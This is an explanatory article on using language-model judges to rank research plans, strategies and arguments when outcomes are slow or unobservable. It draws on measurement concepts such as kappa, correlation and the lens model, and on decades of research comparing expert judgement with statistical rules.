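# Using language models to judge plans, strategies and arguments when outcomes are slow or missing

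## What is being judged when the outcome is missing

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to score or compare pieces of work. Most grade things a person could check on the spot, such as a summary or a chatbot's answer. Increasingly, people also use them to grade work that nobody can check yet, including research proposals, long-range strategies and arguments about what will happen. Suppose a funder has 100 five-year research plans, can back only 10, and asks an LLM judge to rank them all. That success rate is about right for real funding. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (2018) reports that 227 of the 2,063 applications sent to the American Institute of Biological Sciences between 1999 and 2006 succeeded, or 11%.

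The funder gets the ranking the same afternoon, but whether the ranking is good depends on the *outcome*, which is what happens when somebody carries out a plan or, for a claim, the fact that settles it. The funder needs a judge because it doesn't have the outcomes.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes judges by how many items they see at a time. A *pointwise* judge reads one plan and scores it, say from 1 to 10, so ranking the funder's 100 plans takes 100 calls to the model. A *pairwise* judge reads two plans and picks the better. Comparing every pair takes 4,950 calls, or 9,900 if each pair is shown in both orders, which is a sensible precaution because many models tend to favour the item in a particular position. A *listwise* judge ranks several plans at once. Pairwise verdicts show which plans are better than others but not how good any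 of them is, so the funder couldn't learn from them that all 100 are bad. Pointwise scores can show this, provided a 7 stands for the same quality on the first plan as on the last.

Either kind of judge can work from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with instructions for scoring each. The funder's rubric might cover feasibility, cost, the team's record and the importance of the question. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) catalogues the settings that people vary: whether each criterion gets a true/false verdict or a score from 0 to 10, whether the judge writes a critique before the verdict, and whether each call covers one criterion or all of them. For open-ended work, a common choice is to judge one criterion per call, with a critique followed by a true/false verdict. A model choosing from a list of scores is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and Xu,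 Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that models tend to favour options at particular places in the list.

### How outcomes go missing

Delay is the simplest case. The funder's plans run for five years, and their effects on medicine or industry may take longer still. By then the funder will have replaced the model that ranked the plans, probably several times, so evidence of how well it judged will arrive after it is out of use. The usual solution is to measure a *proxy outcome*, which is available sooner and stands in for the real one, as citations do for scientific value.

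Waiting does not reveal what the 90 plans that the funder turns down would have produced, because nobody carries them out, at least not with this money. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty and used bail as its example, because a court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases the defendant. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes work with a microlender that wanted to test an automated system on past loan applications. Where a loan officer had approved a loan and the system predicted default, the lender could check the repayment records to see which was right. Where the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. A funder testing an LLM judge on old applications is in the same position.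 It can find out whether the LLM judge would have avoided past failures, but not whether it would have picked out the rejected plans that would have succeeded.

Even the plans that are selected don't give clean evidence of how good the judgement was, because selection changes them. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, studied 39,337 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for projects of up to five years, of which 17.4% won funding. The agency awarded smaller budgets and shorter durations than applicants had requested, with larger cuts for worse review scores, and its staff negotiated with applicants to fix problems that reviewers had raised. Reviewers therefore scored the plan as submitted, but the results came from a different project. In extreme cases, the judgement causes the outcome. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer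 (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was known for diagnosing typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. His diagnoses always proved right because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next. A top-ranked research plan gets money, attention and good recruits, and some of its later success will come from those.

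Luck is another obstacle. A good plan can fail because its lead scientist leaves, and a weak one can succeed by chance. Suppose a funder backs one plan with a 60% chance of success and another with a 30% chance. The better plan succeeds while the worse one fails only 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7). The rest of the time, both succeed, both fail, or only the worse one succeeds. Real grants look similarly noisy. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (2014) describes earlier studies in which grants with similar review scores varied substantially in impact. This kind of noise averages out over many plans, but Hogarth and colleagues distinguish it from systematic mismatches, like the refused loans, where a larger sample of the same sort may not help.

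Judging is hardest when nobody has defined the outcome. Medical schools call this the "criterion problem". *Artificial or intelligent?* (2018) explains that there is no consensus on what a good doctor is, so a selection test has no agreed target to predict. A research funder has the same problem if it hasn't decided whether it wants treatments, discoveries or well-trained young scientists. Until it decides, the judge's scores can't be right or wrong. Lindner and Nakamura reject citation counts, which are easy to collect, as a measure of impact on their own, partly because authors pick references that help persuade readers. In *LLJ Cards*, a set of guiding questions for people who use LLM judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) want users to write down what they are trying to evaluate, and whether they should evaluate it at all, before they settle on criteria.

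AI safety research has several of these problems at once. Efforts to automate research have mostly focused on fields with a clear test of success, such as mathematics and software, but Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE* that many safety questions have no such test. Some safety research forecasts risks from AI systems that don't exist yet, and some tries to detect deception, which requires working out what a model believes and intends. If AI development speeds up, laboratories may need models to do much of this research, including choosing what to work on, and a poor choice wastes a lot of time. Their benchmark, also called TASTE, uses the preferences of experienced safety researchers in place of the missing outcome.

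### Plans, strategies and arguments

How much a judge can settle before the outcome is known depends on what it is reading. A *plan* sets out steps, resources and dates for reaching a stated goal. Suppose one of the funder's 100 plans proposes to test whether a cheap blood marker gives early warning of kidney disease. It allows two years to recruit 2,000 patients at 10 a week, which would take 200 weeks, or nearly four years. The plan also relies on frozen blood samples, but it has no budget line for storing them and gives no evidence that the marker survives freezing. It calls for following every patient for three years, which the timetable on another page rules out. A careful reader can find all of these problems from the text alone.

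A judge can only forecast whether the clinics will supply 10 patients a week, whether the marker works, and whether any doctor will use the test if it does. The checkable flaws bear on these forecasts (a plan that needs 200 weeks and has about 100 is going to run late), but a plan can pass every check and still fail. Human reviewers seem to have about the same limit. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) reports general agreement that review panels can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones, but real doubt about whether they can predict which of the sound ones will be most productive. An LLM judge that is good at finding errors may therefore be very useful for cutting 100 plans to 40, but of little use for choosing the best 10 of those.

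A *strategy* is a policy for choosing among plans over a long period, while other people are making choices too. The funder might decide to spend a decade on early diagnosis and leave drug trials to industry. A judge can already add up the commitments and compare them with the budget, look for goals that conflict, and check whether the document discusses any alternative or lists the evidence that would change the funder's mind. But most of what matters has to be forecast, including whether industry takes up the trials, what rival funders do, and how the science develops. Strategies are also harder to learn from than plans. A funder that backs 10 plans a year for a decade gets 100 results from the plans but only one from the strategy, and it can't see how the decade would have gone under a different strategy.

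An *argument* offers reasons for a claim, and a judge can ask whether the conclusion follows from the premises, whether the premises are true, and whether the argument persuades. Suppose the cover letter of a cancer proposal argues that every drug that shrank tumours in mice went on to help patients, that this drug shrank tumours in mice, and that it will therefore help patients. The inference is logically valid, because the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The first premise is false, because drugs that shrank tumours in mice have failed in human trials, but the argument may still persuade a reader who doesn't know about those failures. If "every drug" were changed to "most drugs", the premises would no longer guarantee the conclusion, though a hurried reader may not notice.

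Validity of inference is the easiest part to check from the text, because it depends only on how the steps connect. Checking it still takes care. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), on the grading of students' written mathematics, notes that scoring a solution against a rubric and a reference answer depends on logical validity, missing intermediate steps and fine decisions about partial credit, and a cover letter has no reference answer. A judge can check some premises against known facts, but others ("no rival group will get there first") are themselves forecasts. Persuasiveness is the letter's effect on readers. Somebody could measure it right away by asking people what they believe before and after reading the letter, but that would show only how many believed the claim. The danger for a funder is a judge that scores persuasiveness when the question was about truth.

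### Reliability, validity and agreement

*Reliability* is how consistently repeated or parallel judgements of the same item give the same answer. *Validity* is how well a score measures what it is meant to measure, which for the funder means its correlation with the outcome. From here on, "validity" on its own refers to scores, not to the logical validity of an argument. *Agreement* is how often, or how closely, two judges' verdicts match, whether or not either judge is right.

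Suppose two LLM judges each pass verdict on four plans, and the funder, out of curiosity, backs all four anyway.

| Plan | Judge A | Judge B | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | back | back | failed |
| 2 | back | back | failed |
| 3 | reject | reject | succeeded |
| 4 | reject | reject | succeeded |

Suppose two language models judge plans for a funder and agree on every one. If each gives the same verdicts when the funder runs it again, both are also perfectly reliable. They could still be wrong every time, for example if both rate confident prose higher and the confident applicants had the worse ideas.

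Chehbouni and colleagues (2025) link the distinction between reliability and validity to two kinds of error. Random error makes a judge unreliable, as when it gives the same plan a 5 on one run and an 8 on the next. Systematic error, such as adding two points for any famous university, is a problem of validity. Averaging many runs reduces the random error but not the university bonus. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models on pairs of chatbot answers and found some that were consistent but biased. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for consistency across repeated runs, where 1 is perfect. Yet Qwen chose the answer in one particular position about 69% of the time, when a judge with no position bias would have chosen it about half the time.

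Three measures of agreement are common in this literature. The simplest is *percentage agreement*, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Suppose an expert panel also reviews the funder's 100 plans. The panel and the judge each back 10 plans, and four of these are the same.

| | Panel backs | Panel rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge backs | 4 | 6 |
| Judge rejects | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 4 + 84 = 88 plans, or 88%. That sounds excellent until one asks how two lotteries would do. Two random draws of 10 from 100 would share one plan on average and would both leave out 81, for an agreement of 82%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

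$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. In the funder's case $p_o = 0.88$ and $p_e = 0.10 \times 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.90 = 0.82$, so $\kappa = 0.06 / 0.18 \approx 0.33$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale on which 0.33 is only "fair" and "substantial" starts at 0.61, though such bands are conventions. A judge that rejected all 100 plans would have a higher percentage agreement than this one, at 90%, but a kappa of zero.

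*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) compared three language models that had annotated the same material. On one category, their percentage agreement was high but their kappa was low, because one answer dominated. Kappa, too, describes a judge only on a particular set of items. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when validating medical concepts, but only 0.24 after the concepts were perturbed.

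When verdicts are scores instead of yes or no, the usual measure is *correlation*. Pearson's version starts from how far each score lies above or below that judge's own average. Write $a_i$ for this distance on plan $i$ for one judge and $b_i$ for the other, and the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum a_i^2 \, \sum b_i^2}}$$

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line, but it ignores whether one set is higher overall. If experts give four plans 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the judge gives them 3, 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though the judge scores every plan two points lower. For this reason, Han and colleagues don't rely on correlation alone. Of the 54 models they tested as judges of factual answers, 36 correlated with human raters at 0.80 or better, and only 27 of those also passed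 a test based on kappa. How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. A judge that is uniformly two points too harsh does no harm if a funder backs the 10 highest-scoring plans, because the ranking is unchanged. It would do a lot of harm if the funder backed every plan that scored above 7.

Correlation also depends on how much the items vary. Lindner and Nakamura describe a test the psychologist Thorndike devised to select trainee pilots. Scores correlated with finishing pilot school at 0.64 among all applicants, but at only 0.18 among the top-scoring 13%, because so little variation remained. Funders mostly see correlations within a narrow group like this, since 97% of the funded NIH applications had scored in the top 30%. A weak correlation among funded plans is therefore not much evidence against a judge. Even a strong correlation across all 100 plans offers little reassurance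 if it comes from separating the hopeless plans from the decent ones and the funder's difficulty is choosing among the top 20.

None of these formulas depends on where the second set of verdicts came from. If it came from experts, a high figure is evidence of what measurement theorists call *convergent validity*, meaning that the judge agrees with another measure people already accept. If it came from outcomes, the figure is evidence of *predictive validity*, which the funder needs. Chehbouni and colleagues observed in 2025 that early studies of LLM judges relied mainly on convergent validity. The human ratings those studies used as the standard were often of doubtful validity themselves. For a five-year plan, expert verdicts are usually all anyone can get today, and experts have often been poor at predicting outcomes.

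## How well experts predict, compared with statistical rules

The best evidence on expert prediction grew out of a dispute in clinical psychology. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked which of two methods is right more often when predicting how a person will turn out from a file of facts about them. Such predictions inform decisions like whether to parole a prisoner, admit a law student or give a patient shock therapy. In the first method, an expert reads the file and reaches an *overall verdict*, a single judgement that weighs everything at once without a formula. In the second, a clerk applies a *statistical rule*, a fixed formula or table that turns *cues* (scored features of the case) into a prediction.

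The comparison is only fair if both methods start from the same information. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, stress that the kind of data is separate from the way of combining them. For example, a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn" can go into a formula, and a psychologist can interpret a column of test scores by intuition. The funder with 100 research plans could therefore use the same experts with either method. They would score each plan on feasibility, cost and the team's record, and then combine those scores either in their heads or with a formula.

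Meehl's earliest example dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois parolees one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job, and added up the points. Recht (2025) retells the results in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. When two prison psychiatrists predicted that a man would succeed on parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for the points. When they predicted that he would fail, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the points. In Grove and Meehl's account, however, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the points at predicting success. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, whereas the points gave a prediction for every man.

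In a 1943 study, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared counsellors' predictions of students' university grades with those of a formula. The formula used an aptitude test and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well.

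Wittman's 1941 study of shock therapy for schizophrenia is closer to the funder's problem, because most of the cues were themselves matters of opinion. Her 30-item scale ranged from fairly factual items, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, to highly interpretive ones, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. She weighted the items by judgement, based on what earlier studies had treated as important. Across 343 patients, the scale was correct about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%, calculated from the results by category that Grove and Meehl reproduce. So a rule can do well with subjective inputs, which are all a research plan offers on most of what matters.

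### What the meta-analyses found

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, looked for every study in English since the 1920s that had predicted human health or behaviour using both expert judgement and a statistical rule. They pooled the 136 they found, which covered diagnoses, exam results, parole violations and bankruptcies. The experts had more information than the rule in most of these studies, and never had less.

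They counted a method as clearly better only if the gap was about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. By this standard, 64 studies favoured the rule, 64 were roughly ties and eight favoured the expert. In other versions of the analysis, rules were well ahead in 33% to 47% of studies and experts in 6% to 16%. On average, rules were about 10% more accurate. Experience and training made little or no difference to how well experts did against the rule, and experts did worse against it when the case file included an interview. The eight studies that favoured experts had no field or type of expert in common. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance and to the experts' extra information.

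Nearly half the studies were ties, which Grove and Meehl count in the rule's favour because rules are usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But a tie is somewhat reassuring for someone who wants to use expert verdicts as a yardstick, because it means the experts predicted about as well as a decent formula.

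In a later meta-analysis, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) considered only statistical methods and found much the same split. According to Recht's summary, the statistical method did better in 52% of the 48 predictions, the two were comparable in 38%, and the clinician did better in 10%.

Funders choose among people as well as ideas, so studies of hiring and admissions are especially relevant. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies and compared how well predictions from formulas and experts' overall judgements correlated with later success.

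| Outcome | Formula | Experts' overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 0.47 | 0.46 |

A formula fitted to one group of people usually does somewhat worse on the next group. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formula lost its lead on two of the five outcomes but did not fall behind on any. The evidence is weakest for the bottom row, where the experts' figure is based on 161 students. In one of the studies behind that figure, with 38 students, faculty predicted better than the formula (0.74 against 0.54).

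None of these correlations is high. Squaring 0.44 gives 0.19, so the formulas accounted for about a fifth of the variation in job performance. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, recalls an admissions formula that correlated 0.4 with students' later ratings, compared with 0.2 for the committee. A dean dismissed the formula because "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that accounting for 16% of the variance is better than 4%, and asked why anyone should assume that the remaining 84% is predictable. An LLM judge whose scores correlated 0.3 with the success of research plans might be doing as well as the experts, even though 0.3 is much lower than the figures people quote for agreement with experts.

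### Good observations, poor verdicts

A 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn suggests that experts are better at identifying the relevant features of a case than at combining them into an overall judgment. As Dawes describes it, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. These ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, and some of the correlations ran in the wrong direction. But the doctors' coded features did predict survival when Einhorn combined them in a regression, which finds the weights that best fit the outcomes.

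The comparison is slightly unfair to the doctors, who were rating severity, while the regression was predicting survival time. Still, the rated severity of a fatal disease should be related to how soon the patient dies. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing what to look at and coding it, but bad at combining the information. The doctors' expertise was essential in Einhorn's study because they supplied the regression's inputs.

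Kuncel and colleagues use a framework called the *lens model*, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised, to separate the ways in which an expert can lose accuracy. Start with two weighted sums of the same cues, one fitted to the outcomes and one fitted to the expert's verdicts. Four correlations then matter:

- $R_e$ is the correlation between the outcomes and the sum fitted to them, so it measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues.
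- $R_s$ is the correlation between the expert's verdicts and the sum fitted to them, so it measures how consistently the expert uses the cues.
- $G$ is the correlation between the two sums, and is high if the expert's typical weights are close to the right ones.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, and is high if the expert has insights that a weighted sum misses.

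The expert's correlation with the outcome is then

$$r = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Suppose a formula that combines the cues gives predictions that correlate at 0.5 with the success of research plans. A reviewer has nearly the right weights ($G = 0.9$) and applies them fairly consistently ($R_s = 0.8$). With no insight beyond the cues ($C = 0$), the reviewer's verdicts correlate with success at only 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. To match the formula, the reviewer would need a $C$ of about 0.27. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 2008 review by Karelaia and Hogarth in which $C$ was typically zero or very small. On this account, even experts with sensible priorities lose accuracy by applying them differently from one case to the next, and they rarely make up the loss by noticing things the formula misses.

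### Broken legs

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, and then somebody learns that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to trust the 84%, but the formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare. Each such fact is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they might affect quite a few cases. In the funder's pile, the equivalent might be a plan that relies on a hospital that closed last month.

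Grove and Meehl answer with simple arithmetic. Suppose an expert and a formula each predict success or failure for 100 plans, and they agree on 80. They are equally accurate on those 80, and on each of the other 20, only one of them is right. An expert who was right on 12 of those 20 would beat the formula overall. But experts rarely beat the formula in the studies, so when they disagree with it, they can't usually be right more than about half the time.

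Grove and Meehl concede that this reasoning doesn't show that experts should never overrule a formula. Some disagreements come from broken legs, but many come from the expert weighting ordinary cues badly or inconsistently. Suppose four of the 20 disagreements are broken legs and the expert gets all four right, but gets only five of the other 16. The expert is then right on nine of the 20 and the formula on the other 11. Banning overrides would raise the number of correct predictions from nine to 11, and allowing them only for broken legs would raise it to 15.

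It can be hard to tell a decisive fact, such as a broken leg, from a hunch. Grove and Meehl recommend a high threshold for overriding the statistical rule, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested how well experts could apply one. A hip cast meets the threshold because anyone can see it and nobody disputes that it would keep someone from going to the cinema. "This team seems unusually driven" does not, because reviewers may disagree about how driven the team is and nobody has established how much that matters.

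### Information that resists coding

Experts also object that a formula can't use the impressions they get from an interview or a piece of writing. Grove and Meehl reply that anything people can write down can be coded, even if only by counting certain words, and that an expert's impression can enter a formula as a rating, as it did in Wittman's scale. They admit that coding loses some of a narrative's flavour. But if that flavour helped much with prediction, experts who had it should have predicted better than the formula in more than eight of the 136 comparisons.

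Statistical rules don't always predict better than experts. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit*, a 2006 review of 12 studies, found that physicians were more accurate than scoring systems at predicting which patients would die, using information from the patients' first 24 hours in intensive care. The physicians' diagnostic odds ratio, a measure of how well a method separates the patients who die from those who survive, was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.08). Physicians at the bedside presumably knew things that the scoring systems left out, so this isn't quite Meehl's comparison, but it does show that a rule can predict less accurately than experts when its cues leave out too much.

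That possibility is more worrying for research plans than for parole. Most of the 136 studies were about people with fairly standard files, such as test scores, case histories and criminal records. A research plan may succeed or fail because of one step in its method that no general list of cues would cover. The record of statistical rules is therefore a strong reason to distrust how experts combine a plan's scores, but a weaker reason to think that a short list of scores captures everything worth knowing about the plan.

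### The complaint about short-term outcomes

Most of the studies predicted outcomes such as first-year grades or a later diagnosis, because researchers can collect those quickly. Dawes admits that the findings could be different for outcomes that take decades, but he calls this objection an argument "from a vacuum". The distant future is harder to predict by any method. Experts are already less accurate than the rules on short-term outcomes, so they would do better on long-term ones only if the rules' accuracy fell faster than their own, and Dawes knew of no evidence or argument that it does. He adds that critics had failed to produce a counterexample in the 25 years since Meehl's book.

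The lack of counterexamples that Dawes cites mostly reflects a lack of studies. In the same article, he says he would like to predict the "professional self-actualization" of graduate students, and notes that nobody could measure it until at least 20 years after they finished their doctorates. A critic who began such a study in 1954 would barely have had results by 1979.

Rules may also plausibly lose accuracy faster than experts do, because they are fitted to past cases. Recht points out that statistical rules often become less accurate within a few years as circumstances change, and that technology companies constantly retrain theirs for this reason. A funder with a ten-year horizon can't keep its rule up to date this way, because its newest training data come from plans it chose ten years ago. An expert can at least try to allow for what has changed since.

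Kuncel and colleagues address a similar worry, that a rule for predicting job performance will stop working when the job changes. They argue that a weighted sum still predicts fairly well when the ideal weights shift, unless a cue that used to be a good sign becomes a bad one, which they say nobody has observed in hiring. This is more reassuring for cues like a team's record than for a cue like "uses the leading method in the field", which could easily count against a plan once the method goes out of date.

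So Dawes's reply is enough reason not to assume that long horizons favor experts, but it doesn't establish that rules still predict better than experts at those horizons.

### How keeping score by averages favours rules

Recht argues that once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score, a statistical rule is bound to do well. This would explain Meehl's result without assuming any weakness in human psychology.

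Let the outcome $y$ be 1 if a plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. A forecaster gives each plan a probability of success $p$, and receives a penalty $S(p, y)$ that depends on how wrong it was. In Meehl's set-up, two plans with the same cues must get the same prediction. Now sort the plans into groups with identical cues. Suppose group $g$ holds a fraction $w_g$ of all the plans, a share $s_g$ of its plans succeed, and each of them gets the prediction $p_g$. The average penalty is then

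$$\sum_g w_g \big[(1-s_g)\,S(p_g, 0) + s_g\,S(p_g, 1)\big]$$

The forecaster can minimise this one group at a time, and within a group the only fact about the plans that matters is their success rate $s_g$. With the Brier score, a common penalty equal to $(p-y)^2$, the bracket becomes $(1-s_g)\,p_g^2 + s_g(1-p_g)^2$, which is lowest when $p_g = s_g$. The best prediction for each plan is therefore the success rate of its group.

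Suppose 20 plans have identical scores on every cue and six of them succeed. Giving each plan a 30% chance results in an average Brier penalty of 0.21. If a reviewer instead gives half of them 10% and half 50%, based on hunches unrelated to the outcome, the penalty rises to 0.25. Varying the forecasts lowers the penalty only if the reviewer can tell which plans will succeed from something that isn't among the cues.

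Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of metric settles which method is best. He says it requires a small set of possible outcomes, information in a form that a machine can process, and a future that resembles the past. Meehl thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, and never proposed doing away with clinicians.

A research funder only partly meets these conditions. It can treat "did the plan work?" as a yes-or-no question, but that ignores plans that failed at their stated goal and discovered something better. It also can't group plans by their full text, because no two texts are the same and each group would contain only one plan. Somebody first has to reduce each plan to a few cues, and the argument doesn't include a method for choosing them.

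Recht's argument also leaves part of the evidence unexplained. It shows only that the best possible rule, chosen with hindsight, can't do worse than anyone who has only the same cues. We need the studies, and something like the lens model's account of inconsistent experts, to show that a rule built in advance from limited data will do better, or to give a reason to expect that Burgess could match psychiatrists just by counting points.

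Average success rates matter even to someone who makes a decision only once, such as a funder choosing its strategy for the next decade. Grove and Meehl ask anyone who doubts this to imagine a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette once and can choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with a single live round and the other with five. The prisoner should pick the revolver with one round, even though he will never play again. The funder's harder problem is that few organisations have followed a similar strategy in similar circumstances, so there may be no success rate worth using.

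### When expert intuition earns trust

Some experts do have good intuitions. Kahneman came from a tradition that studied errors of intuition, and Klein from one that studied skilled professionals at work. They expected to disagree on many issues, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they largely agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. It depends on how predictable the expert's environment is and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities, which usually takes prompt and clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether an intuition is sound.

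An anaesthetist sees within minutes how a patient responds to a dose, and does so thousands of times. A grant reviewer may wait five years to hear how a plan turned out, if anyone tells her, and learns nothing about the plans she turned down. By Kahneman and Klein's test, her forecast of which plan will change medicine deserves little trust. But she has probably seen many experiments fail because the sample was too small or the control group was wrong, some of them her own, so her opinion on those points is worth much more. An expert verdict on a plan therefore mixes judgements of very different quality, and you can't tell from a single score from 1 to 10 how much of each went into it.

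Politics is a harder case than medicine. A *Foreign Policy* article co-written by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and quoted by Farnam Street, says that most experts do only slightly better than chance at predicting events five years ahead. Tetlock's later work is less bleak. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and colleagues say the results undercut the common generalisations that specialists struggle to beat well-informed generalists and that accuracy falls as forecasts reach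 further ahead.

These forecasts are some of the best evidence on expert judgement over decades, but they cover only two topics. Tetlock and colleagues chose both because change is slow and rare, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. When borders hardly ever move, a rule that always predicts "no change" will be right almost every time, so a high hit rate is weak evidence of skill. The study does show that the value of expertise can differ between two questions that look equally hard. A funder therefore can't assume that reviewers who are good at predicting one kind of result will be good at predicting another.

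Most long-range forecasts can't be scored. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked into historical forecasts and found that many were too imprecise to judge true or false. Others depended on data that agencies may no longer collect when the forecast comes due. Experts whose predictions can't be scored don't get the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary.

### Is an LLM judge more like the expert or the formula?

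An LLM judge doesn't earn the good record of statistical formulas just by running on a computer. Grove and Meehl (1996) call a procedure *mechanical* if it follows fixed steps, and *actuarial* only if those steps come from how often things actually happened. In their example, a computer-printed interpretation of a psychological test doesn't become a statistical prediction just because a machine produced it. The same applies when a language model reads a plan and gives it a 7. Nobody has fitted the 7 to the outcomes of past plans, and the model reaches it by weighing everything at once, as an expert would.

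A language model may still be consistent, as a formula is. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, a 2025 pilot study, had people and language models assess the same invented offenders with a standard checklist. The models agreed with one another more than the human assessors did, and they gave higher risk scores. Because the offenders were invented, there were no outcomes to check the scores against. In the lens model's terms, a consistent judge has a high $R_s$ but may still use bad weights.

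Researchers need real outcomes to measure how well models predict. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked them to assess each person's risk of being arrested again. For comparison, they trained a conventional machine-learning model on 4,000 cases, using 91 variables from administrative records. GPT-5 outperformed the conventional model without being trained on arrest outcomes for this task.

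This result is striking because statistical rules had almost never lost in seventy years of comparisons, but 113 cases is a small test. It also differs from Meehl's comparison because the two sides had different information. GPT-5 read what people had said at their hearings, while the trained model had only the administrative variables. GPT-5 may have won because it could read the transcripts, rather than because it weighed evidence better.

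A hospital study helps to separate these explanations. *From Clinical Judgment to Large Language Models* (2025) used 404 cases from electronic health records to test predictions of emergency visits and unplanned admissions within 30 days. A specialised model trained on such records made its predictions from the original data. GPT-5 turned the same data into short written case descriptions, which 35 physicians and eight language models then assessed, so the language models had no information that the physicians lacked.

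The study measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who later had the event than to one who didn't have it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | AUROC | Correlation with physicians' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Best language models | 0.74 | 0.51 to 0.65 (all language models) |
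| Physicians, pooled | 0.65 | not applicable |

With no extra information, the language models did worse than the trained model but better than the physicians. Together with the parole result, this suggests that a language model's advantage over a statistical rule comes from reading material the rule can't use, while the rule is still better at combining the evidence. This is based on only two studies, and in the hospital study GPT-5 both wrote the case descriptions and was one of the judges, so the descriptions may have suited the language models better than the physicians.

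The physicians' performance ranged from 0.55 to 0.83, and three of the 35 beat the trained model. Only a track record on new cases could show that those three are really better, because the top three of any large group will look good partly by luck. A funder trying to find the best experts would face the same problem. Grove and Meehl make a similar complaint about clinicians who assume that they must be among the few who can beat the formula. Confidence wouldn't identify the better physicians either. Across the physicians' predictions, it had almost no correlation with performance (0.07), which fits Kahneman and Klein's warning. For the trained model, the correlation was 0.21.

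A funder also can't reliably tell good scores from bad ones by checking whether the model's explanations sound sensible. Laqueur and Copus found that GPT-5's stated reasons did not reliably explain its predictions. A critique may praise a plan's feasibility, for example, even if feasibility had little to do with the plan's high score.

The hospital figures also show that choosing a model by its agreement with experts can mean choosing a less accurate one. The language models matched the physicians more closely than the trained model did, but the trained model predicted more accurately.

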